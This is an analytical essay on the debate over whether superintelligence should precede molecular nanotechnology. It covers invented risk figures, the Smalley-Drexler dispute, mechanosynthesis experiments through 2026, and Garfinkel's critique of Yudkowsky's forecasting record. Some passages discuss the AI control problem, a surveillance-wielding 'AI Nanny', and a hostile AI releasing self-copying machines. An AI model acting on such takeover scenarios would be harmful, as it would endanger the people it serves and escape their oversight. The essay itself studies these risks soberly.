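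In the same post, Yudkowsky was less certain that nanotechnology itself would lead to disaster. In 1999 he had expected almost everything Drexler described to follow within a year of the first assembler. He was now willing to believe that the technology would develop gradually. A machine might make 90% of its own parts and still need a computer chip from a factory, so many countries could reach full self-copying at about the same time. A country that got there a week early would still have to design and debug its weapons, while its rivals kept their nuclear missiles. But he wondered whether mutually assured destruction would hold after an intelligence report that Russia was a year away from the technology.

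In 2000 he wanted AI to come first in order to prevent a war. By 2008 he had added another reason, which was that he expected nanocomputers to help somebody build a hostile AI, and this could happen even without a war.

Both men's arguments assume that nanotechnology would not help with AI. Bostrom mentioned a possible exception in 2002. Nanotechnology would make uploading much easier, so anyone who thought the first superintelligence should start as a human mind, as den Otter did, might want nanotechnology first.

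Yudkowsky's post suggests a problem with that plan. If nanocomputers already existed, the first working uploads might run at ten thousand times human speed and do about a year of research in an hour. If they used that year to make themselves ten times faster, they would do more than a decade of research in the next hour. A team with a one-day lead could leave everyone else far behind. If people developed uploading before nanocomputers, the first uploads might run at a hundredth of human speed, and a one-day lead would matter very little. On this account, it is safer for uploading to develop slowly, and nanotechnology would rule that out.

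Surveillance could be another exception. Molecular sensors might help inspectors enforce limits on AI, although they would also help a dictator.

### What extra time is worth

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) went further than saying which technology should come first. He wrote that the way to minimise the overall risk seemed to be to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible." Care and speed conflict if care takes time, and the paper does not explain how much speed to give up for greater care.

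In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom repeated that people would face only the risks of superintelligence if they built it first, but the risks of both technologies if they built nanotechnology first. There could therefore be a case for hurrying superintelligence even if it was the riskiest technology of all. But he now pointed out that this argument assumed superintelligence would be equally risky whenever it arrived. He thought the risk would probably fall a good deal over several decades, mainly because researchers would have longer to work on what he called the control problem, which is how to make a superintelligence do what its makers intend. Most of the best ideas about this problem were less than about ten years old.

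Bostrom also distinguished two kinds of risk. A state risk, such as nuclear war between rival countries, builds up for as long as people remain in a dangerous situation. A step risk comes from making a particular change, and making the change faster does not necessarily reduce it, just as running across a minefield does not make the mines safer. He thought the creation of superintelligence might be a step risk if the AI improved itself quickly once it got started.

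Hurrying reduces state risks but leaves less time for the preparation that reduces step risks. Bostrom judged that state risks were low in 2014. He thought a disaster that ended humanity's prospects was very unlikely within ten years if technology stayed as it was, so a ten-year delay would add little risk and might make the later step much safer. If nanotechnology gave many rivals new weapons, each further year without a superintelligence would be more dangerous, and the case for delay would be weaker.

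Delaying a dangerous technology helps only if people use the extra years well. Bostrom found an argument in Drexler's writings for starting dangerous research early. It holds that society will not prepare for a technology until it sees serious work under way, and that work begun early will take longer to succeed because the supporting technologies are still primitive. An early start could give people more years of real preparation. Bostrom did not endorse this kind of reasoning, which depends on predicting how the public will react, but the argument is a good reason not to count every year of delay as a year of progress on safety.

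Delay also gives chip-makers time to build faster computers. *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's guide to this part of the book, says that Bostrom shared Yudkowsky's worry about faster computers. Waiting would help most if safety research advanced while computing power did not.

### An example with invented risks

Suppose nanotechnology carries a 20% risk of extinction if it comes first, but only 5% if a benevolent superintelligence already exists. Suppose also that AI carries a 30% risk if built now and 15% if built after twenty years of preparation. These invented figures only illustrate how the comparison works.

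| Order of events | Risk from nanotechnology | Risk from AI | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI now, then nanotechnology | 5% | 30% | 66.5% |
| Nanotechnology, then AI with no useful preparation | 20% | 30% | 56% |
| Nanotechnology, then AI after twenty years' preparation | 20% | 15% | 68% |
| AI after twenty years' preparation, then nanotechnology | 5% | 15% | 80.8% |

If the risk from AI is the same whenever it arrives, AI should come first, as Bostrom argued in 2002. Developing AI before nanotechnology raises the chance of survival from 56% to 66.5% without preparation, and from 68% to 80.8% with it.

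But if putting AI first means building it now, nanotechnology first is slightly better, with a 68% chance of surviving both compared with 66.5%. The twenty years of preparation improve the odds more than the protection a hurried AI would have given. This holds only if preparation cuts the risk from AI to just under 17% or lower. If preparation cut that risk only to 20%, the chance of surviving both would be 64%, and building the AI now would be better.

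Other dangers could also change the result. A one-in-500 chance each year of an unrelated fatal disaster would lower the 68% to about 65% over the twenty years. If nanocomputers made it easier for careless people to build an AI, and this raised the AI risk from 15% to 20%, the 68% would fall to 64%.

The best outcome in the table requires twenty years of preparation and no nanotechnology in the meantime. Whether to try for it depends on when nanotechnology is likely to arrive. If preparation cuts the AI risk only to 20%, waiting gives a 76% chance of survival if AI still comes first and 64% if it does not. Waiting is then better than building the AI now unless nanotechnology has more than about a 79% chance of arriving within the twenty years. In the Plan, Yudkowsky gave a 95% chance that it would arrive between 2002 and 2020. On that forecast, building the AI immediately would have been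 the right choice even if preparation could have cut the AI risk by a third.

### AI as a guardian

Other writers wanted AI as a protection against nanotechnology without adopting Yudkowsky's idea of a race to build AI first. Ray Kurzweil saw friendly AI as a defence against self-copying machines. In his 2010 film *The Singularity Is Near*, part documentary and part fiction, a computer character called Ramona saves the world from microscopic robots.

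Kurzweil's estimate of the danger helps explain why a defender might need to think quickly. In *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, Kurzweil (2006) started from Freitas's copying time and concluded that self-copying machines would probably need weeks to spread across the planet. A government committee might take that long to decide what to do. But Kurzweil also supported secure control signals and limits on self-copying, so he was not relying on AI alone.

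Ben Goertzel's AI Nanny, which he described in 2012, would have a wider role. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would prevent dangerous uses of technology and hold back more powerful AIs until people understood them better. Its makers would stop it from rapidly increasing its own intelligence and instruct it to hand over power within 200 years. In terms of the example, Goertzel wanted a limited AI to come first so that everyone had time to prepare for full superintelligence and nanotechnology.

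Yudkowsky had already argued against such plans in his 2008 chapter. He wrote that an AI with a fixed limit on its abilities makes no difference if it is too weak to stop people from building unlimited ones, because somebody eventually will. Goertzel's answer was to give the Nanny surveillance and robots. That might work, but a machine able to police every laboratory on Earth would already have to be safe, and its makers would have to make it safe without the centuries of preparation it was supposed to provide.

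### If AI brings nanotechnology with it

Superintelligence might arrive only shortly before nanotechnology. Bostrom expected the first superintelligence to quickly develop molecular manufacturing, along with weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. If the AI was benevolent towards everyone, this would be the order he wanted, with a protective AI arriving before the weapons. But if it obeyed one government, that government would have the kind of advantage Gubrud feared. Its rivals might see this coming and attack before the AI was ready, which would make the 5% risk in the example much too low.

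AI might even be the reason nanotechnology arrives first. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate this would require total research effort to grow 600-fold over the decade, and even their conservative projection is ten-million-fold growth. After allowing for slow experiments and equipment shortages, they still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

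They include nanotechnology among the destructive technologies that could follow. Some of the work would suit AI well, because designers can simulate molecular machines on a computer. Building the first ones would still require laboratory experiments, which are harder to speed up.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some problems to arrive before superintelligence does, so they reject the idea that people only need to align a superintelligence and can leave everything else to it. Whether nanotechnology is one of these early problems depends on how long AI takes to get from the level of a good human researcher to superintelligence. In 2003 Bostrom thought this might take days. If technology advanced at ten times the normal pace, five days would bring fifty days' worth of progress, which would hardly matter, but five years would bring fifty years' worth, which might be enough to develop assemblers.

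Governments would also have less time to think. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours if events had moved ten times as fast. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

A crash programme to build AI could therefore cause nanotechnology to arrive first, the outcome it was meant to prevent. People would then face the full 20% risk from nanotechnology, without a superintelligence to defend against it, followed by the 30% risk from a hurried AI. Their chance of surviving both would be 56%, the lowest in the table.

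## Did the nanotechnology forecasts come true, and what follows if not?

As of late 2026, no laboratory was known to have built a general-purpose assembler, and no country had fought a war with weapons made by one. The dates that Yudkowsky and Drexler forecast had passed. Yudkowsky had guessed 2010, had been 95% sure the technology would arrive in a period ending in 2020, and had expected nanowar before 2015. Drexler's date was 2015.

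Some strategists had shared the expectation, including the retired American admiral David Jeremiah, who told a 1995 Foresight conference that military nanotechnology could upset the balance of power even more than nuclear weapons had. Kosal (2014), in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology*, a study for a US defence programme, wrote that the idea of a new class of nanotechnology weapons "remains to be realized". By then manufacturers were making ordinary nanomaterials by the ton.

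What we can infer from the missed dates about Yudkowsky's judgement, or about the danger, depends partly on why nobody built assemblers. One eminent chemist had argued since 2001 that assemblers were impossible.

### The Smalley–Drexler debate

Richard Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering buckyballs, hollow cages of carbon atoms. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he gave two reasons Drexler's machines would not work, which he called the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems.

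When two atoms bond, the atoms around them shift too, so Smalley thought a machine would need to control perhaps a dozen atoms at once, with a finger for each. The fingers would not all fit, because they would be made of atoms too. They would also bond to whatever they were holding and be unable to release it.

Smalley also pointed out that a single machine placing a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to place the 6 × 10²³ atoms in just 12 grams of carbon. Making anything useful would therefore take an enormous number of machines, which is why self-copying mattered so much to Drexler's original idea.

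Drexler, Freitas, Merkle and several colleagues replied that nobody had proposed a finger for every atom. A tool would hold a single reactive fragment, and the solid structure on either side would keep the neighbouring atoms in place. Enzymes and ribosomes already do precise chemistry without fingers. They also cited a 1999 experiment at Cornell University in which Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee bonded a carbon monoxide molecule to an iron atom with a microscope's needle. This was probably the bonding experiment that Yudkowsky took as a sign that nanotechnology was close.

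Drexler and Smalley argued again in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley now accepted that something like an enzyme could guide a chemical reaction, but he argued that enzymes work in water and that a machine that depended on them could not make steel or silicon chips. He did not see how a mechanical arm could guide a reaction without them. "You need something very much like an enzyme," he wrote, as quoted in the online discussion *grey goo is unlikely*. Drexler answered that his factories would work without any liquid, and that holding molecules in exact positions would replace an enzyme's grip. Smalley ended by accusing him of frightening children with stories about self-copying robots.

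Smalley's fat-fingers objection applied to a machine Drexler had not designed. He later asked a much better question, which was how many reactions would work in practice, and how reliably, if a tool simply pushed molecules together. Drexler had calculations showing that some ought to work, but nobody knew how many would, and only experiments could settle it.

### The assessments of 2004 and 2006

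In 2004 Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, and Drexler published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* in the journal *Nanotechnology*. Like Foresight's Guidelines that year, they argued that useful manufacturing did not require free-living replicators. Fixed factories could make the parts for more factories, so production could still grow exponentially. They thought a free-living replicator would be very difficult to build and that few people would have a reason to try, but they still wanted governments to prohibit it.

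This greatly weakened the case for worrying about a grey goo accident, but it didn't weaken Gubrud's argument, because the arms race he described required only factories that could quickly build more factories. Phoenix and Drexler agreed that weapons were the more serious problem, because they would be easier to make than replicators and would attract more money.

The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, examined the feasibility of molecular manufacturing in *A Matter of Size* (2006). Its committee found that people could calculate how such systems might perform, but could not reliably predict which chemical reactions they could carry out, how fast they would run or how many errors they would make. The committee did not call the idea impossible, and it recommended funding experimental research to test the theory.

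The committee's finding counts against Yudkowsky's dates more than against the feasibility of Drexler's machines. If experts could not predict the error rates in 2006, Yudkowsky had no good basis in 2000 for being 95% sure that the technology would arrive within a particular 18-year period.

### Diamond, then silicon

Freitas and Merkle did try to get from theory to experiment. They led the Nanofactory Collaboration, whose *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a proposed machine that might fit on a desk and turn natural gas or propane into diamond-like products. They wanted to begin with mechanosynthesis (forming chemical bonds by mechanically moving molecules into position), then develop programmable assembly, then get many tools working in parallel, and finally build the factory. They planned to complete the first three stages by 2023 and have nanofactories on the market by 2030.

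The best account of what happened is *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* by titotal (2023), a pseudonymous computational physicist. Almost all the group's published work was theoretical. One paper simulated a tool meant to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. titotal compares this to laying a brick by gluing it to your hand, gluing it to the wall and then tearing your hand away. In the simulation, a tool that held the carbon with germanium atoms pulled the pair back off the surface four times out of five, and a silicon version did so every time. In a later simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe. The tools would also ruin one another if they touched.

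Only one experimental team joined, under Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had publicly criticised Drexler's ideas. The team started work on diamond in 2008 and after ten months had only a few blurred images of the surface. Moriarty told titotal that the main problem was a damaged needle. On silicon, researchers can usually repair the needle by pressing its tip into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the needle to a piece of metal, repair it and move it back. The team switched to silicon and was able to flip atoms back and forth, but did not build anything.

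In September 2023 titotal called this line of research "fairly dead" and guessed that Drexler's kind of nanofactory was at least 60 years away at the current rate, if it was possible at all. Within three years CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose researchers included Freitas and Merkle, had done on silicon roughly what the simulated tool was meant to do on diamond.

The work used an inverted scanning tunnelling microscope. The standard instrument holds a sharp needle over a flat surface, and researchers have little control over the exact shape of the needle's last few atoms. In the inverted version, they scatter identical molecules on a silicon wafer, where the useful ones stand upright on three legs, and then bring a small, flat-topped silicon chip up to one of them. The molecule, whose shape is known down to the atom, acts as the tool, and the chip is the surface they build on.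 *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) demonstrated the method by removing hydrogen atoms from a chip.

The next step was to add carbon, which Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) did in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. Their tools each carried two carbon atoms on a germanium atom, with an iodine atom as a cap. The researchers removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip to make a reactive spot, then took off the cap and lined up the tool. With the voltage off, they brought the two surfaces together, moving 50 trillionths of a metre closer on each try, until the carbon bonded to the chip and stayed there when they pulled back.

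This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team arranged nine pairs of atoms in an X. It also made four-atom chains by attaching new pairs to pairs already in place. Building two chains side by side took four transfers, with success rates between 84% and 97%. Multiplying those rates gives about a 70% chance of completing all four without a mistake.

The tools behaved much less predictably on bare silicon. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found that the tools left their carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and in many of the others pulled off a silicon atom instead. The carbon bonded almost exactly as strongly to the tool as to the chip. The team then made a tool with shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of the germanium, which gave it a firmer hold. The new tool pulled off a silicon atom in all 163 attempts.

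The sticky fingers problem was therefore real but had a solution, at least for these reactions. Chemists could change what the tool released by redesigning it or preparing the surface. Moriarty had told titotal that nobody had yet assembled even a simple three-dimensional structure with this kind of microscope, and the chains were a small step towards doing so.

An assembler is still very far off. Cowie and colleagues worked in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero, and every transfer used up a tool. The simplest replicator that Freitas described in 2000 had about 70 million atoms. At a 93% success rate, the chance of completing even 100 steps without a mistake is about one in 1,400. For an even chance of placing 70 million atoms one at a time without a mistake, researchers would need a failure rate of about one in 100 million. Correcting mistakes during assembly would make this easier,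 and Blue and colleagues did remove some stray silicon atoms.

In 1996 the Foresight Institute offered the $250,000 Feynman Grand Prize to whoever first built two devices. One was a working robotic arm that fits inside a cube 100 nanometres wide. The other was a calculator that fits inside a cube 50 nanometres wide and can add two eight-digit binary numbers. Nobody had won the prize a quarter of a century later, and the Ottawa papers describe neither device.

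### DNA and protein machines

Drexler originally expected engineers to begin with biological molecules, and progress with them has been faster. Researchers can fold DNA into boxes, flasks and other shapes, and titotal describes a DNA robot that one team used against tumours in mice. A British team made a molecular arm that picks up a smaller molecule, swings it across and releases it when the acidity of the surrounding liquid changes.

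Protein design has advanced too, especially since researchers began using AI for it. David Baker, a biochemist at the University of Washington, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins. In 2022 his laboratory reported proteins that fit together as an axle and a rotor. They had no motor, so the parts shifted between positions at random.

These are the machine parts Drexler wanted, but they mostly assemble themselves in water and cannot build a wide range of products to order. It is also unclear how they would lead to the dry, stiff machines of *Nanosystems*. titotal asks why a wobbly biological arm would hold a reactive tool more steadily than a computer-controlled microscope can.

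### Why have assemblers not arrived?

Assemblers may be impossible. Living cells rule out the broadest version of this claim, because they contain molecular machines and copy themselves. Smalley argued more narrowly that a dry mechanical system could not do chemistry with the necessary control. The experiments of 2026 weaken his argument, but a machine that can build almost anything needs far more than the few reactions they demonstrated.

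There is much stronger evidence that the work was harder than Drexler's followers expected. The only team that tried to work on diamond for the Nanofactory Collaboration failed partly because of the difficulty of repairing a needle, the kind of problem that calculations leave out. Even the Ottawa company, with more than 40 authors on one paper, was placing carbon atoms only by the dozen 37 years after IBM wrote its initials in xenon atoms.

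Lack of money also mattered. In 2000 the US government announced a national nanotechnology programme worth nearly half a billion dollars a year, but most of the money went to materials, electronics and medicine. J. Storrs Hall, who had signed the 2001 reply to Smalley, argues in his book *Where Is My Flying Car?* that established scientists took over the word "nanotechnology" for their own work and discredited Drexler's to protect their funding. Hall is a partisan, but very few people were in fact trying to build an assembler, and progress was fastest once a company employed dozens of people to do it.

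Difficulty and lack of money probably explain most of the delay, since funders avoid work that looks very hard. If so, the history is evidence against the first step of the founding argument, that nobody could hold nanotechnology back for long. Indifference delayed it more than fifteen years past Yudkowsky's date, without a ban.

Someone could also reply that the forecasts were wrong only about the date. This reply is hard to refute because it can be repeated every year. It would be more convincing if its supporters named results to expect along the way, such as ten times as many atoms in a structure every few years, or the same success rates at room temperature. Going from 18 atoms to 70 million takes about 22 doublings. If the number doubled every year, an assembler-sized object would arrive in the late 2040s, and if it doubled every three years, in the 2090s. Nobody has enough data to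 say which is closer, and an object with enough atoms would not necessarily work as an assembler.

With AI, progress could be faster than any such projection. titotal wrote the 2023 post in response to "diamondoid bacteria", Yudkowsky's phrase for the self-copying machines that a hostile AI might release. titotal doubted that AI would help enough. Calculations in quantum chemistry are approximate and slow, and somebody still has to order parts, prepare samples and find out what went wrong with the last experiment. To avoid these delays, an AI would first need a large automated laboratory, which would itself take years to build.

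Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, answered that this missed the main question, which was whether a million superintelligences could build assemblers in a few years, with a cooperative country supplying the labour. He agreed that ordinary human science would probably not have produced them within a lifetime. He guessed there was a 50% chance that the superintelligences could make some very powerful kind of nanofactory, but only about a 5% chance that they would make it from diamond-like material. titotal gave at most a 10% chance that a self-copying diamond-like factory was possible even in principle, but was more than 95% sure that some self-copying machine more impressive than bacteria was possible.

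They disagreed much less about chemistry than about how much intelligence can achieve without waiting for experiments. The record of human laboratories is weak evidence on that question, but it does suggest that the unexpected problems arose in the experiments, where thinking faster helps least.

### Garfinkel's argument from the track record

In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was almost certain to lose to AI and should try to "die with dignity". Two months later Ben Garfinkel replied in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk more weight than those of anyone else who was clever and had thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel's first piece of evidence was Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast.

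Garfinkel used such an old example because it was similar to the new one. In both cases Yudkowsky was far more confident than most people that a new technology would soon kill everyone. He had also thought hard about nanotechnology before making his forecast. Garfinkel acknowledged that Yudkowsky had been about 20 at the time. He also acknowledged picking his examples because they were bad.

Some readers thought the example was worthless because Yudkowsky was so young at the time. One compared it to digging up a school essay, and pointed out that Yudkowsky's website asks people to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Garfinkel replied that teenagers who write foolish essays do not usually found an organisation and spend years of their careers acting on them. Another reader thought better of Yudkowsky for acting on what he believed.

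Garfinkel is right that the forecast was more than a youthful opinion. Yudkowsky repeated it in the Plan, with percentages, and asked people for money based on it. But his age at the time affects how much we can infer from it about him decades later. Many people become better forecasters after the age of 20, and his disavowal is some evidence that he had noticed a problem.

Yudkowsky had discussed the forecast himself six months before Garfinkel's post. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) is a dialogue criticising other people's methods of predicting AI. In it, a character named after him brings up "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 expected nanowar before 2015. The character accepts that readers might find this relevant, but he dislikes it when people who were wrong in their youth conclude that nobody else can do better. He adds that in 1999 "almost nobody is putting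 probability distributions on things", and that the futurist at least made a plain prediction and could see that it had failed.

The last point is a good one, since a vague forecast would have taught him nothing. The excuse about probability distributions is weaker, because Yudkowsky knew how to state his uncertainty but greatly underestimated it. Nine months after the 1999 message, he gave a probability distribution for nanotechnology in the Plan, and the technology did not arrive within the period to which he had given 95%.

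Defenders also pointed to Yudkowsky's 2008 essays as proof that he had learned from his mistakes. Garfinkel replied that they mostly explain why Yudkowsky took so long to see the danger of AI. This is a fair description. In *Raised in Technophilia*, for example, Yudkowsky does not ask whether he had been too sure of the date for nanotechnology.

### Ngo's objection

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing. Yudkowsky had been among the first to take AI risk seriously, and many people who once dismissed the subject had moved towards his view. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was often overconfident, but wrote that in new fields "a mixed track record is the price of entry". People who never make bold claims don't build up a record of failed ones. He advised readers to correct for the overconfidence but still pay close attention to Yudkowsky's ideas.

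Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was unusually original, but didn't think this made Yudkowsky's probability estimates more believable, because the first person to take an idea seriously may also believe it on too little evidence.

The percentages can matter a great deal. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, gave the example of someone deciding whether to work on preventing a pandemic that could kill everyone. That work saves humanity's future only if AI does not destroy it anyway, so lowering the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe from 95% to 50% makes the work ten times as valuable, because the chance that it matters rises from 5% to 50%. But for someone choosing a research problem in AI safety, the same difference might change very little, and Ngo's advice would be more useful.

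Garfinkel later conceded that his post had not adequately supported its main conclusion about deference, and that he should have explained how he chose his examples. He stood by the claim that they suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

### How much does one missed forecast show?

A single miss can be informative if the forecaster was very confident. If Yudkowsky put half of his remaining 5% on dates after 2020, he gave what actually happened only a 2.5% chance. Suppose someone began 90% sure that his ranges were sound, and saw a 10% chance that they were so narrow that events would fall beyond the late end 30% of the time. After this miss, that person should think there is a 57% chance that the ranges were that narrow. The 30% is an invented figure, but similar figures give similar answers.

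This conclusion is about the ranges Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Applying it to his views in 2022 assumes that he had not improved, which a single forecast cannot show.

Counting more forecasts would help only if they weren't chosen for being right or wrong. Garfinkel looked for failures, and people who admire Yudkowsky tend to remember successes. The Plan's list of CRNS dates avoids this problem because Yudkowsky wrote all seven down together before anyone knew the outcome. Four of the dates have now passed. Nanotechnology, adults re-engineered to be more rational, and AI did not arrive by their dates. The fourth date was for headbands linking a brain to a computer. Shops were selling crude ones by 2020, so whether that forecast came true depends on how good a link he had in mind.

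Three clear misses in the same direction are worse than one, but not three times as bad, because a single mistaken assumption could have made all three dates too early. Yudkowsky seems to have expected technology in general to advance as fast as the early Web. He did not always err in this direction. One defender recalled that he later expected computers to take longer to master the board game Go than a colleague expected.

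### What does survival show?

In 1999, Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival. Our survival so far does not strictly refute that forecast, because he gave no date by which the catastrophe would happen. Even if he had meant by 2026, survival would be only moderate evidence against him. Someone who initially thought a 70% risk and a 5% risk equally likely to be the right estimate should, after surviving, give the 70% figure a probability of about 24%.

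The state of nanotechnology research is much better evidence against the forecast dates than human survival is. If nanotechnology had arrived in 2010 and killed everyone, nobody would be left to notice that the forecast was right, so any survivors were bound to find that this had not happened. But they could have found the research far more advanced than it was in 2025, when laboratories were still learning to remove single hydrogen atoms.

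The failed forecasts of when assemblers would arrive are not evidence about what would happen if they did. Gubrud argued in 1997 that countries armed with assemblers could not keep the peace. No country has had any yet, so his claim is as strong or as weak as it was then.

### Does it matter for AI?

Some critics have used the nanotechnology episode to argue against worries about AI more generally. A satirical post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their money and careers, pretends to revive the 1999 plan. The author, who cites an essay from November 2025, supposes that 10⁵² people could live in the future, so even a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance that rushing to build a friendly AI would save them is worth a trillion lives today. The author calculates that donors should be willing to spend $3 quadrillion, at $3,000 a life, and asks for a million dollars a year.

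The post's multiplication is correct, and its joke is that a method that can justify spending any amount is not a useful guide to spending. But Yudkowsky did not rely on tiny probabilities in 1999. His mistake was thinking that nanowar was likely. In 2007 he argued against the kind of reasoning the post makes fun of, under the name "Pascal's mugging".

The science writer Adam Becker makes a broader criticism in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He places Yudkowsky's ideas within a Silicon Valley faith in salvation through technology, and argues that much of this faith has little basis in science. Such a history can help explain why people were so ready to believe that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, but it cannot show whether a particular machine is dangerous, because that depends on the machine itself.

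The two forecasts differ most in whether the technology arrived. The nanotechnology forecast failed at this first step, whereas capable AI now exists and people can study how it behaves. They mainly disagree about whether much more powerful systems would be hostile and whether anyone could control them, and a wrong date for assemblers has almost no bearing on either question. It matters more for stories in which an AI quickly kills everyone with molecular machines, because those stories still require the chemistry to be easier for an AI than it has been for people.

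Garfinkel still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a few per cent, which he called extremely high. If a reader gives equal weight to one adviser who puts the risk at 95% and another who puts it at 5%, the average is 50%. If the reader then cuts the first adviser's weight to a fifth because of his record, the average falls to 23%. That is a large drop, but a 23% risk of catastrophe would still be serious.
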